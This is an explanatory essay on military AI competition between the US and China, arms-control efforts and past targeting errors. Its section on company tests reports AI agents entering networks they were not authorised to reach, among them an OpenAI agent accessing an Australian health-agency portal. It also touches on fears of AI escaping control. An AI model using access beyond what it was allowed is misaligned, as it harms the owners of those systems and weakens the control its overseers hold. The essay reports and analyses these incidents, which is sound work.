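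The officials preparing the command set out a timetable in a memo on 30 November, which Vincent (2026) obtained and reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. They plan to send President Trump their choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and to have the command working by 1 October. A new combatant command needs authority from Congress, but the officials wrote that Hegseth could delegate powers he already has if Congress does not act.

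They gave the command the task of "winning the cost exchange", which means making the enemy spend more than one's own side. If a $5,000 drone forces the enemy to fire a $500,000 interceptor, the attacker wins the exchange by 100 to 1. Jervis used the same comparison to measure whether attack or defence has the advantage in an arms race. A rival that cannot cheaply offset American drones has more reason to build its own. The command could also buy cheap interceptors, which would have the opposite effect.

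### China's "intelligentised" warfare

Chinese officers say they are preparing for "intelligentised" (智能化) warfare, in which AI helps to find targets, make plans and control uncrewed weapons. They see it as the third stage of a modernisation that began with machinery and continued with computer networks. *Codifying intelligentized warfare* (Mayer, 2025) traces the decisive change in doctrine to the 2020 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, from China's National Defense University, which treats intelligentised warfare as the main form of future conflict and emphasises making better decisions than the enemy. Yuan (2026) notes that 2035 is an important date in the Chinese military's plans.

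Chinese discussion of military AI extends beyond specialists. According to the notes to *PLA Daily translation reflections on warfare brought by AGI*, the army's official newspaper had published more than 70 instalments of a column on intelligentised warfare by April 2023. China displayed uncrewed combat aircraft and large underwater drones at a parade in Beijing in September 2025.

Purchasing documents give a less polished picture than doctrine or parades. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) examined thousands of requests to suppliers that the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024 to learn about its plans for AI in command, cyber operations, surveillance and targeting. Such requests show what officers want, but not whether anyone delivered it or it worked. In *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, Wang, Lathrop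 and colleagues (2026) find that many Chinese planners are starting to see that AI could create weaknesses for an enemy to exploit.

Ding Yi and Jiang Tianjiao, two scholars at Shanghai universities, give an explanation of China's build-up that almost exactly matches the spiral model. In *美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击* (Ding and Jiang, 2025), a paper on the impact of American military AI on strategic stability, they argue that AI surveillance could help the United States find Chinese missiles and submarines. AI could also improve American missile defences, which might then stop any Chinese missiles that survived a first strike. They conclude that China has to respond with missiles that are harder to find and intercept, and with drones, electronic warfare and better ways of hunting submarines. They warn that this could worsen a spiralling arms race and a "security dilemma" (安全困境).

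Ding and Jiang first propose that China improve its own AI forces, which would continue the spiral they describe. They want China to be able to counter American AI forces and perhaps "overtake on the bend" (弯道超车), a Chinese expression for passing a leader at a turning point. They also recommend better early warning, to give leaders more time to decide, and international rules for military AI.

The Chinese government takes a similar position but admits less. The State Council Information Office's white paper, *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), blames the arms race on "a certain country" that seeks "absolute strategic superiority". Guo and Yu's *全面阐释政策实践,展现中方坚定决心,中国时隔20年再发军控白皮书* gives the Chinese wording as 个别国家, which could mean one country or a few. The white paper denies that China takes part in any arms race and adds that "a stronger Chinese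 military always adds strength to the world's peaceful forces". If the government believes this, it shows the failure of imagination that Butterfield described.

Mokry (2025), in *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda*, reads the white paper less charitably, as part of China's effort to shape new security rules and challenge American behaviour while being open only when it suits China. The white paper states that openness about intentions and policies matters most in current conditions, but statements of intention are the hardest kind of openness for a rival to check.

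In a position paper that its disarmament ambassador presented in December 2021, China warned that military AI could deepen "strategic miscalculation" and escalate conflicts, as Lonergan recounts. The country also calls for human control, but it defines unacceptable autonomous weapons narrowly. In a 2022 paper for United Nations talks, China listed several features of such a weapon, including that nobody could stop the weapon once it had started. A drone that chooses its own targets but has an off switch would probably fall outside that definition.

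### Russia and Britain

Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, told students in 2017 that whoever led in AI would rule the world, but that nobody should have a monopoly on it. Since then, the war in Ukraine has shaped Russian programmes more than any doctrine has. Ukraine created a separate branch of its armed forces for uncrewed systems in 2024, and Russia followed in 2025. This is evidence that enemies copy each other's weapons, but because the two countries were already at war, it doesn't show that arming to deter provokes a rival in peacetime.

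In November 2024 Putin approved a new version of Russia's nuclear doctrine, which allows Russia to consider using nuclear weapons if it has reliable information that a massed air attack has crossed its border. The doctrine lists drones among the aircraft and missiles that could make up such an attack. A large swarm that accidentally crossed the border because of a navigation fault might therefore meet one of the conditions, even if it carried no nuclear weapons. Russian leaders would still have to judge whether the information was reliable, and Ukraine has sent many drones into Russia without a nuclear response.

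Britain, which also has nuclear weapons, cites a rival's behaviour as its reason for building military AI. In its Strategic Defence Review of June 2025, the government called Russia an immediate and pressing threat and promised a "digital targeting web" by 2027 that would connect sensors, weapons and decision makers with the help of AI. It expects the network to deter Russia by making British forces deadlier, so the British case fits the first link better than Hegseth's memorandum does.

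### Fear and ambition in the same documents

American and Chinese sources each cite the other side's arms, as the spiral model predicts. Hegseth pointed to adversaries' drones in June. The United States also declined to support a resolution on autonomous weapons, which The Cipher Brief attributes to its need to keep its lead over China and Russia. Ding and Jiang write that American AI forces China to respond. Xiao writes in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, a Chinese account, that China's investment in advanced industries made American officials fear for their country's leading position, and that they answered with export controls and a plan for "winning the AI race".

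Neither the United States nor China can easily show that the other started the competition in military AI, because each could describe the other's earlier steps as a threat. In 2014 the Pentagon announced a plan to use robotics and autonomy to offset Chinese and Russian advances. In April 2017 it set up Project Maven to analyse drone video with AI, and that July China published a national plan to lead the world in AI by 2030.

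Both governments also want more than safety. Lonergan quotes President Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins" and a Chinese five-year plan that calls for seizing the "commanding heights" of science and technology. Mearsheimer would reply that dominance is the best form of safety, so it is hard to tell from these statements, or from Hegseth's memorandum, whether a state is arming out of fear or ambition.

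Taiwan complicates the question further. Ding and Jiang object that American modernisation weakens China's ability to fight in the areas around it. Chinese readers may take this to mean defending the coast, while readers in Taiwan will take it to mean an invasion, and the same drones could be used for either. China could fear the United States and also be determined to control Taiwan, a combination Glaser called greedy and insecure.

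It would be more informative to know what each side would do if the other stopped. Hegseth set no condition under which his department would slow down. Ding and Jiang favour cooperation with the United States, but alongside a Chinese build-up. The documents support the second link fairly well, because each side cites the other's weapons as a reason to build. They give less reason to think that reassurance alone would stop either of them.

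### Scharre's objection and the new budgets

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Scharre argued that the competition in military AI was not an arms race. By the standard definition, rivals in an arms race increase their forces or military spending unusually fast in response to each other. Spending on military AI was too small to qualify, at around 1 per cent or less of the American defence budget.

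Figures from the time support him. Pentagon investment in AI grew from about 600 million dollars in fiscal year 2016 to 927 million in 2020, according to *人工智能军事化的挑战及中美合作应对探讨* (Zhu, 2021), a Tsinghua University paper on the risks of military AI. That is fast growth, at about 11 per cent a year, but the 2020 figure was little more than a thousandth of the defence budget.

For fiscal year 2027 the Pentagon asked for more than 52.8 billion dollars for its autonomous warfare group, which exceeds its request for the entire Marine Corps. That is over 50 times the AI figure for 2020, and about 3.5 per cent of a total military request of roughly 1.5 trillion dollars. The 2020 and 2027 figures are not directly comparable, because much of the new money would buy airframes, engines and explosives. The 2027 figure is also a request, made through a special budget bill, rather than money Congress has approved.

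It is harder to show that China is speeding up in response. China publishes no figure for military AI, and its official defence budget has grown steadily by about 7 per cent a year for several years. Its real spending is probably higher than the official figure, but we can't tell from that whether spending has accelerated. On current evidence, the United States meets the spending half of the definition, but nobody outside China can confirm the other half.

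Scharre thought the competition could be dangerous even if budgets stayed small, because armed forces might skimp on testing to avoid falling behind. Hegseth's instructions about imperfect alignment and 30-day updates are what Scharre was worried about.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The United States had already made this commitment with Britain and France in 2022, so China's agreement left Russia as the only one of the five oldest nuclear powers without a similar public commitment. Before the agreement, The Diplomat's *Can China and the US Find Common Ground* (2024) argued that such a deal would offer China little, because the United States would be giving up nothing new. Breaking Defense (2025) published a proposal that Trump and Xi invite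 other nuclear powers to join and have their officials decide how to implement and verify the pledge.

The pledge covers the decision to use nuclear weapons, but not the software that detects an attack or ranks the possible responses. A president who approved a launch after only a brief look at the software's assessment would still have kept the pledge. Ding and Jiang argue that officers will rely on such software whatever the rule about the final decision, because they will have little time and tend to trust machines. Ding and Jiang cite a Carnegie Mellon University project, supported by the American military, that cut decision time from about 20 minutes to 20 seconds.

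Talks between the United States and China then stalled. China raised AI as an area for cooperation when Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, but CNAS (2026), an American think tank, reported that no further discussions had taken place by May 2026. CNAS urged both governments to let experts discuss AI in nuclear operations in detail. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by CISS, a centre at Tsinghua University, reports that the two leaders agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue when they met in Beijing that month.

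In September 2026, during Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a regular dialogue on "Super Intelligence", its term for AI in general, and a communication channel for incidents. Lonergan points out that neither would limit anyone's weapons, and neither has any means of enforcement or verification. In its account of the meeting, China affirmed that "AI must be kept under human control".

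Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails". The columnist Catherine Thorbecke noted in December that he gave no details. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included this agreement.

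The missing text matters because Bessent's version would be much broader than the nuclear pledge. A strict reading would forbid a drone to return fire by itself, while a looser one would allow it if an officer had switched the drone on. If an American drone sank a Chinese patrol boat without a person approving the strike, Chinese leaders might conclude that the United States had broken its word, while American officials thought they had kept it.

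### Rules on autonomous weapons

Other attempts to write rules have involved more countries. Neither the United States nor China joined the final declaration at a February 2026 summit on responsible military AI in A Coruña, Spain, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. The Chinese delegate still called for military AI to be "human-centered".

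On 21 November 2026, governments at a United Nations arms conference in Geneva agreed to start drafting international rules on autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. The Science Diplomat reported that month that experts have two years to write a text, and that governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules.

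If the American command keeps to its timetable, it should have been operating for about a year when the experts finish in late 2028. Armed forces will have bought large numbers of weapons and trained people to use them, so governments may accept only rules that their weapons already meet. Clear definitions could still help. CSIS recommends that the American definition of an autonomous weapon include software that commands other weapons. Otherwise, a state could require human approval for each drone's attack but have a program give it.

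### Why software is hard to inspect

Any limit on autonomy would be hard to enforce. Ding and Jiang point out that inspectors are used to examining missiles, test sites and nuclear material, whereas military software can run in ordinary data centres. Even with full access, inspectors might not be able to tell from a model's billions of numbers how it will behave. Developers also update models so often that a correct assessment may soon be out of date. Private companies do much of the development, so an agreement would have to cover more organisations than a nuclear treaty does.

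Engineers can solve part of the problem by calculating a digital fingerprint of a program, a short code that changes if anyone alters even a single line. Inspectors could approve one version of a drone's software, record its fingerprint, and later check that the drones still run that version. But if a state put altered software on 20 of its 1,000 drones, inspectors who tested 50 at random would have more than a one-in-three chance of missing all 20. Software, unlike a missile silo, can also be swapped quickly, so the state could install the approved version before an inspection and replace it afterwards.

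### Confidence-building without limits on weapons

Because limits are so hard to verify, Lonergan and Horowitz both favour voluntary confidence-building measures like those the superpowers adopted in the Cold War. Lonergan's case starts from the two countries' intention to keep competing. Neither would lose an advantage from a measure that left the balance of power unchanged, and both have said they worry about AI in nuclear decisions. Better communication could prevent some accidental or inadvertent escalation even if relations stayed hostile.

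The two governments would first have to agree on what counts as an incident. Lonergan notes that China sees AI as a possible danger to the Communist Party's rule as well as to international security. Chinese officials might want to use the new channel to complain about an American chatbot that spreads criticism of the party, while American officials might want to reserve it for drones and cyberattacks. In *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, Jiang suggests a concern the two sides could share. Jiang, who also co-wrote the article on American military AI, says Beijing is increasingly worried about technologies that link different kinds of warfare, as when an attack on a satellite affects nuclear forces.

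Horowitz's proposals deal more with the weapons themselves. In *AI and International Stability* (2021), he and Scharre suggested that armed forces mark autonomous vehicles so that others know they are dealing with a machine, keep such vehicles out of some areas, and share testing methods. They also proposed an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the 1972 US-Soviet naval agreement. A ship's captain can use judgement to apply a rule against simulated attacks, but for a drone, engineers have to turn the rule into exact distances, speeds and signals before launch.

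Exact rules have an advantage, because a rival can check from outside whether they are being followed. In the earlier example of two swarms over a strait, one drone's swerve set off the fighting. If both states had agreed to keep their drones five kilometres apart and to switch on targeting radar only after a warning signal, the swerve would probably not have looked like an attack run. Each side could also have monitored the other's distance without seeing any code.

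Such rules would not help if a fault made a drone break them. Its owner would then have to use the incident channel to explain what had happened, and the drone's records of what it had detected and why it had fired would make the explanation more convincing. But those records might also show a rival how to deceive the drone, so a government might prefer to keep them secret even when they would prove its account was true.

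## Incidents: errors and escalation with automated and AI systems in use

Automated weapons attacked the wrong targets long before armed forces had drone swarms. These mistakes are the most direct test of the argument's last two claims, that people have too little time to check what a machine reports and that the resulting errors start wars. The older systems followed fixed rules and did not learn from data, but their crews had to judge a computer's output within minutes, as officers using AI do now.

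### The Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988, during the Iran-Iraq War, the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. Iran Air flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighter jets also used. Seven minutes later the cruiser shot the airliner down, killing all 290 people on board. The crew had mistaken the airliner for an F-14 fighter diving towards them.

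The ship used Aegis, a combat system that tracks aircraft by radar and guides missiles to them. A navy inquiry under Rear Admiral William Fogarty compared the recorded data with the crew's reports to the captain. Aegis had correctly tracked the airliner climbing and transmitting a civilian code, but sailors reported that it was descending and gaining speed. One also attributed to it a military signal that probably came from another aircraft, on the ground at Bandar Abbas. The inquiry blamed stress and expectation, since the crew had heard warnings about F-14s and were already in a fight. The captain, Will Rogers, had less than four minutes between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire.

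The machine's main fault was the design of its displays. The large ones did not show altitude, so sailors had to read successive figures from a small screen to work out whether an aircraft was climbing. But the figures were correct, and Rogers made the opposite mistake from automation bias by relying on his crew when he should have relied on the machine.

Rogers also had a reason to fear waiting. In May 1987 the frigate USS *Stark* had held its fire as an Iraqi jet approached, and the jet's missiles killed 37 sailors. The *Stark*'s crew failed to fire on a real threat, and 14 months later, in the same waters, Rogers's crew fired on a false one. These are the two errors in the always/never dilemma.

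Iran did not attack American forces in revenge for the airliner, and about two weeks later it accepted a ceasefire with Iraq. Some historians think the shooting contributed to that decision, because Iranian leaders believed it was deliberate and expected the United States to enter the war against them. If so, their misreading of the event helped persuade them to stop fighting. A rival as strong as the United States might have reacted differently.

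### Patriot batteries in 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado on 23 March, killing both crew members, and a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet on 2 April, killing its pilot.

In the first case, the Patriot's computer classified the descending Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. A British inquiry found that the software's definition of such missiles was too broad. The Tornado's identification system had probably failed as well, and the battery lacked the communications equipment that would have given its crew a wider picture. The crew had about a minute to decide and little information to check the classification against. They accepted it and fired.

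In the second case, the machine error was a false radar track of a ballistic missile. According to Scharre's account in *Army of None*, an officer ordered the launchers made ready while the battery was in an automatic mode, in which ready launchers fire at any target the computer classifies as a threat. The launch resulted from a human misunderstanding of what the battery would do once its launchers were ready.

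The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, found in 2005 that the Patriot operated largely automatically and that the army had trained crews to trust the software. That made sense for a heavy missile attack, in which people would react too slowly, but Iraq fired few missiles while many allied aircraft were flying.

American forces still had this problem two decades later. In December 2024 the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired at two American jets returning to their aircraft carrier in the Red Sea. It hit one, whose crew ejected, and missed the other, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*. A network that shares aircraft positions had been down for about three hours that evening, and the ship's systems listed the jets as "unknown". The navy's inquiry found that the crew had a "false belief" that the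 network and the identification system were working, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). It also blamed the captain, judging his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to The Washington Times (2025).

All these cases support the fourth link, because people were in charge and still failed to catch the error in time. They are weaker evidence for the fifth, because each happened during fighting that had already begun, and every aircraft except the Iranian airliner was on the same side as the people who fired.

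### The Chinese ship, spring 2026

An error against a rival in peacetime would be a better test, and one nearly occurred in 2026. The United States was at war with Iran but at peace with China when American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East. CNN made this public on 18 September (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*). The sequence below follows Schuler's summary (2026, *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*).

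1. An analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest, the list of its cargo.
2. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted signals and wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme.
3. The analyst used AI again to turn this finding into a standard intelligence report.
4. The report circulated within the military, which began to prepare an interception.
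5. Aircraft took off, and armed personnel got ready to board.
6. Officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence, discovered the mistake and stopped the operation.

The chatbot misidentified the cargo, but people decided to rely on it. The analyst passed on its answer without finding the error, and others acted on the report before anyone had checked its basis. The second use of AI probably made this easier, because a false finding in the usual format looks like the work of a careful analyst. A reader might also have thought that public and secret sources independently supported the finding, when one program had interpreted both.

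Accounts differ on who caught the mistake. Schuler credits officials who reviewed the intelligence, while The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits a special operations analyst who found that AI had generated the report. The newspaper may have confused this person with the analyst who used the chatbot. Neither account gives the date or the time between the report and the cancellation. The safeguards worked, though late, if a review is required before any boarding, but the United States was lucky if someone merely happened to have doubts.

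CNN's story relies entirely on four unnamed sources. Two described the preparations to board, and the other two said that aircraft were in the air. CNN could not find out what the ship was actually carrying. It was also unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or one built by the government, according to Ornedo (2026), in *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*.

The American government has neither confirmed nor denied the account. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not answer CNN's questions, and US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, did not immediately respond to the news agency AFP. A defence official told The Daily Beast that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports or alleged plans.

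Three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked the inspectors general, who audit departments from within, to investigate. They also wanted to know whether AI-enabled targeting had led to other serious, undisclosed failures. According to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026), the senators criticised the administration for revoking National Security Memorandum 25, President Biden's policy on AI in national security. Neither inspector general appears to have announced an inquiry since.

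### Whether a boarding would have meant war

One of CNN's sources said the false report "almost started a war". That is possible, but the United States has made similar mistakes about China without AI. In July 1993 American officials accused a Chinese cargo ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American forces followed it for weeks, until China agreed to an inspection in a Saudi port. Inspectors found none of the chemicals. The United States refused China's demand for an apology, but neither side used force.

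In May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after the CIA, using outdated maps, mistook it for a Yugoslav military office. Three Chinese journalists died. Many people in China thought the attack was deliberate, and crowds damaged American diplomatic buildings, but the two governments did not fight.

On this evidence, boarding the ship in 2026 would probably have caused a severe diplomatic crisis without escalating further. The risk of escalation would have been higher if the ship's crew had resisted, or if Chinese warships had been close enough to intervene. The *Yinhe* dispute lasted long enough for governments to negotiate an inspection, but in 2026 the aircraft were in the air before anyone found the error. China might have learned of the accusation only when the boarding began.

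China's response after CNN's story was mild. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quoted Shen Yi of Fudan University, who warned of the risks of putting speed before verification. The boarding China was responding to had not happened. Xi Jinping was also due in Washington four days after the article appeared, which gave both governments a reason to keep the matter quiet.

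The American push for speed may have made such an error more likely. Officials told CNN that the United States must not fall behind China or another adversary in AI, The Jerusalem Post reports. Agencies use different tools and have no common standard for checking the tools' output. The Pentagon office that oversees responsible use of AI had filled only 3 of its 10 authorised posts by February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026), which covers a report by Congress's auditors. A fully staffed office might not have caught one bad report, but it could have set rules for checking such reports.

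Commanders also see benefits. In August, Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads Special Operations Command, said that faster intelligence work with AI had enabled missions that were impossible years ago (Defense One (2026)). He also warned that AI fakes were undermining leaders' trust in digital information. Leaders who distrust everything might miss a real attack, so Bradley's two remarks describe both misjudgements in Horowitz's model of how armed forces learn to use new technology.

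The senators' letter also cites an American strike that hit a girls' school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026. The strike reportedly killed at least 175 people, including about 120 children (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). According to press reports, an AI targeting platform had relied on outdated geographical data.

Nobody outside the military can yet say how much of that error came from AI. Old data also misled the CIA in Belgrade, when people did the work by hand. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once ran the Pentagon's Project Maven. He said that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence, and that targeting had declined as a profession over two decades. AI may still make the problem worse. If software proposes targets ten times as fast and the same number of people check them, each target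 gets a tenth of the attention.

### Company tests that reached outside networks

In 2026 several AI systems also entered computer networks that their developers had not meant them to enter. These were commercial models being tested at AI companies, with no connection to any weapons programme. But armed forces are developing AI for cyber operations, and a military system could enter a rival's network unintentionally in the same way.

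In the best-documented case, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a data portal run by Services Australia, the agency that handles Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026) reports that this happened on 18 June 2026, while the agent was researching public spending on medicines during an internal exercise. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that the agent did not access individual medical records.

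OpenAI discovered the breaches in August. It told the Australian authorities only in September, through a general email address (Gibson, 2026, *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the matter on 23 September. He called it "obviously unacceptable" (Gulf News, 2026, *Australia PM calls OpenAI health website breach 'obviously unacceptable'*) but said the wider government network was safe.

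OpenAI apologised within a week. Its *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) described the breaches as "a new kind of cyber incident" and offered to help governments work out how to identify and disclose them. The company also agreed to send its chief strategy officer before a parliamentary committee in Sydney, according to SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026). On 2 October it disclosed a breach of another Australian agency (ABC News' *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* (2026)).

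Besides the Australian case, models from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other companies' networks during tests, Biddle (2026) writes in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*. American legislators responded with a bill to require an emergency "kill switch" for AI systems, and Senator Bernie Sanders proposed halting AI development. Biddle thinks that fear of AI escaping human control has drawn attention away from the incident with the Chinese ship, where a person was supervising the chatbot throughout. The complaint is fair, because that incident came much closer to a clash between armed forces. But the company breaches are better evidence that a capable system can attack a target nobody chose for it.

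If an American military AI agent strayed during a test into a Chinese network that helps control missiles, Chinese officers would see an intrusion from an American military source and couldn't tell that nobody had ordered it. The new channel between Washington and Beijing for AI incidents could help, but only if the Americans knew what their agent had done. OpenAI took about two months to notice, and China might have only hours to decide how to respond.

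States have so far tolerated many cyber operations that strayed beyond their targets. In June 2017 Russian military hackers released NotPetya, a destructive program aimed at Ukraine. It spread to companies around the world and caused about $10 billion in damage, according to a White House estimate. Western governments imposed sanctions but did not go to war. Australia, as an American ally dealing with a private company, had even less reason to retaliate. Neither case shows how a government would react if it found an intruder in its nuclear command system during a crisis.

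### Drones and missiles against nuclear-armed states

The sceptics' best evidence is from 2025, when drones hit military targets in three nuclear-armed states and none of those states used a nuclear weapon.

Two weeks after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-controlled Kashmir, India responded on 7 May 2025 by attacking sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-controlled Kashmir. Over the next three days both sides used drones on a large scale, the first time two nuclear-armed states had done so against each other. India said Pakistan had sent 300 to 400 drones towards 36 places in one night. On 10 May Indian missiles struck Pakistani air bases, including one near the headquarters that manages Pakistan's nuclear arsenal. The two countries agreed to a ceasefire that day.

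AI seems to have played a modest part. India used the Harop, an Israeli drone that can home in on radar signals by itself or be steered by an operator. This kind of homing is decades old and does not need machine learning. India also credited Akashteer, an automated network that combines radar data and helps assign air-defence weapons to targets. Crewed jets and ordinary missiles did much of the serious damage. The fighting showed that two nuclear powers could exchange large numbers of drones and stop, but it hardly tested what happens when software chooses the targets.

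An earlier incident between the same countries is closer to the fifth link. On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile into Pakistan, another nuclear power. The missile damaged property but killed nobody. India admitted the mistake two days later and at first blamed a technical malfunction. It later dismissed three officers for not following procedures. Pakistan protested but did not retaliate. But relations were fairly calm that month. Had the missile landed on 9 May 2025, Pakistan would have had strong reason to think the launch was deliberate.

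On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked bombers at several Russian air bases, some of them thousands of kilometres from the front. Its security service had smuggled 117 small drones into Russia in trucks and launched them near the bases. Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft. American officials estimated that about 20 were hit and 10 destroyed, including bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. Russia's nuclear doctrine allows it to consider using nuclear weapons if an attack on critical military sites threatens its ability to retaliate. Russia nevertheless responded with conventional missiles and drones.

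This attack involved more AI than was used in South Asia, though people chose the targets and the time. Ukraine's security service said that pilots steered the drones through Russian mobile networks, and that some drones that lost their signal used AI to follow a planned route to their targets. It did not say how many. Nobody has independently established whether the attack would have done less damage without the AI.

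These cases weaken the claim that new weapons will quickly turn a conventional war into a nuclear one. They are less informative about accidents, because the attacks of 2025 were deliberate and the victims knew who had launched them. Russia also still had its submarines and land-based missiles, so losing some bombers did not endanger its ability to retaliate, which Waltz thought kept nuclear powers calm. Two cases are also limited evidence, because even if each had carried a 10 per cent chance of nuclear escalation, there would have been an 81 per cent chance that both ended without it.

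The Ukrainian attack also gives some support to the third link. Drones that cost perhaps a few thousand dollars each destroyed bombers that Russia no longer builds, because the bombers were parked in the open and Russia did not expect an attack. Other governments can see that a surprise attack with cheap drones works. Those with more hangars and better guards will have less to fear, but a government with neither may feel pressure to get its aircraft off the ground at the first warning.

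### Counting the uses that went well

Incidents can prove that a kind of failure is possible, but estimating its rate also requires a count of the times when nothing went wrong, and even a good count can be misleading. The Defense Science Board put the number of coalition flights in the main month of the 2003 war at about 41,000. Patriot batteries shot down two of those aircraft, or roughly 1 in 20,000 flights. The batteries engaged only nine Iraqi missiles, so two of the 11 targets they attacked, or 18 per cent, were friendly aircraft. A commander deciding whether to trust a Patriot's next alarm should look at this second figure, although a pilot would care about the first.

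There are no public figures for how many reports American analysts wrote with AI in the spring when the chatbot misread the ship's manifest, or for how often analysts made errors that serious without AI. One such error in 200 reports would be alarming, but one in 200,000 might be a lower rate than when people wrote every report alone. A fair comparison would give analysts with and without AI the same intelligence to analyze and count the serious mistakes each group missed.

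Even a very low error rate matters if use grows quickly. Suppose one AI-assisted report in 100,000 wrongly leads a military to prepare an operation against a rival. A military that produces 10,000 such reports a year would expect this to happen once every ten years. At a million reports a year, it would expect this ten times a year, and its reviewers would have to stop the operation every time.

Secrecy makes military AI look more reliable than it is, while selective reporting makes it look less reliable. The public learned of the Chinese ship months later, and only because four people talked to reporters, so other near-misses have probably stayed hidden. Governments have a motive to hide them, and a chatbot's part in an error may go unnoticed if nobody asks how an analyst wrote a report. But journalists are also unlikely to hear about it when software correctly shows that a suspicious ship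 is harmless. Reporters and politicians may also blame AI for mistakes that armed forces made without it, such as using old maps.

Civil aviation has a partial solution. In the United States, pilots and air traffic controllers can report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, which removes their names and publishes the lessons. Regulators also know how many flights take place. An armed force could keep its reports secret but let cleared inspectors see how many errors occurred and how many times its systems were used. The three senators asked about failures that the military had not disclosed, which would supply part of the error count. To judge whether AI has made such failures more common, the inspectors would also need the total number of uses, and the same two figures for analysts who worked without AI.
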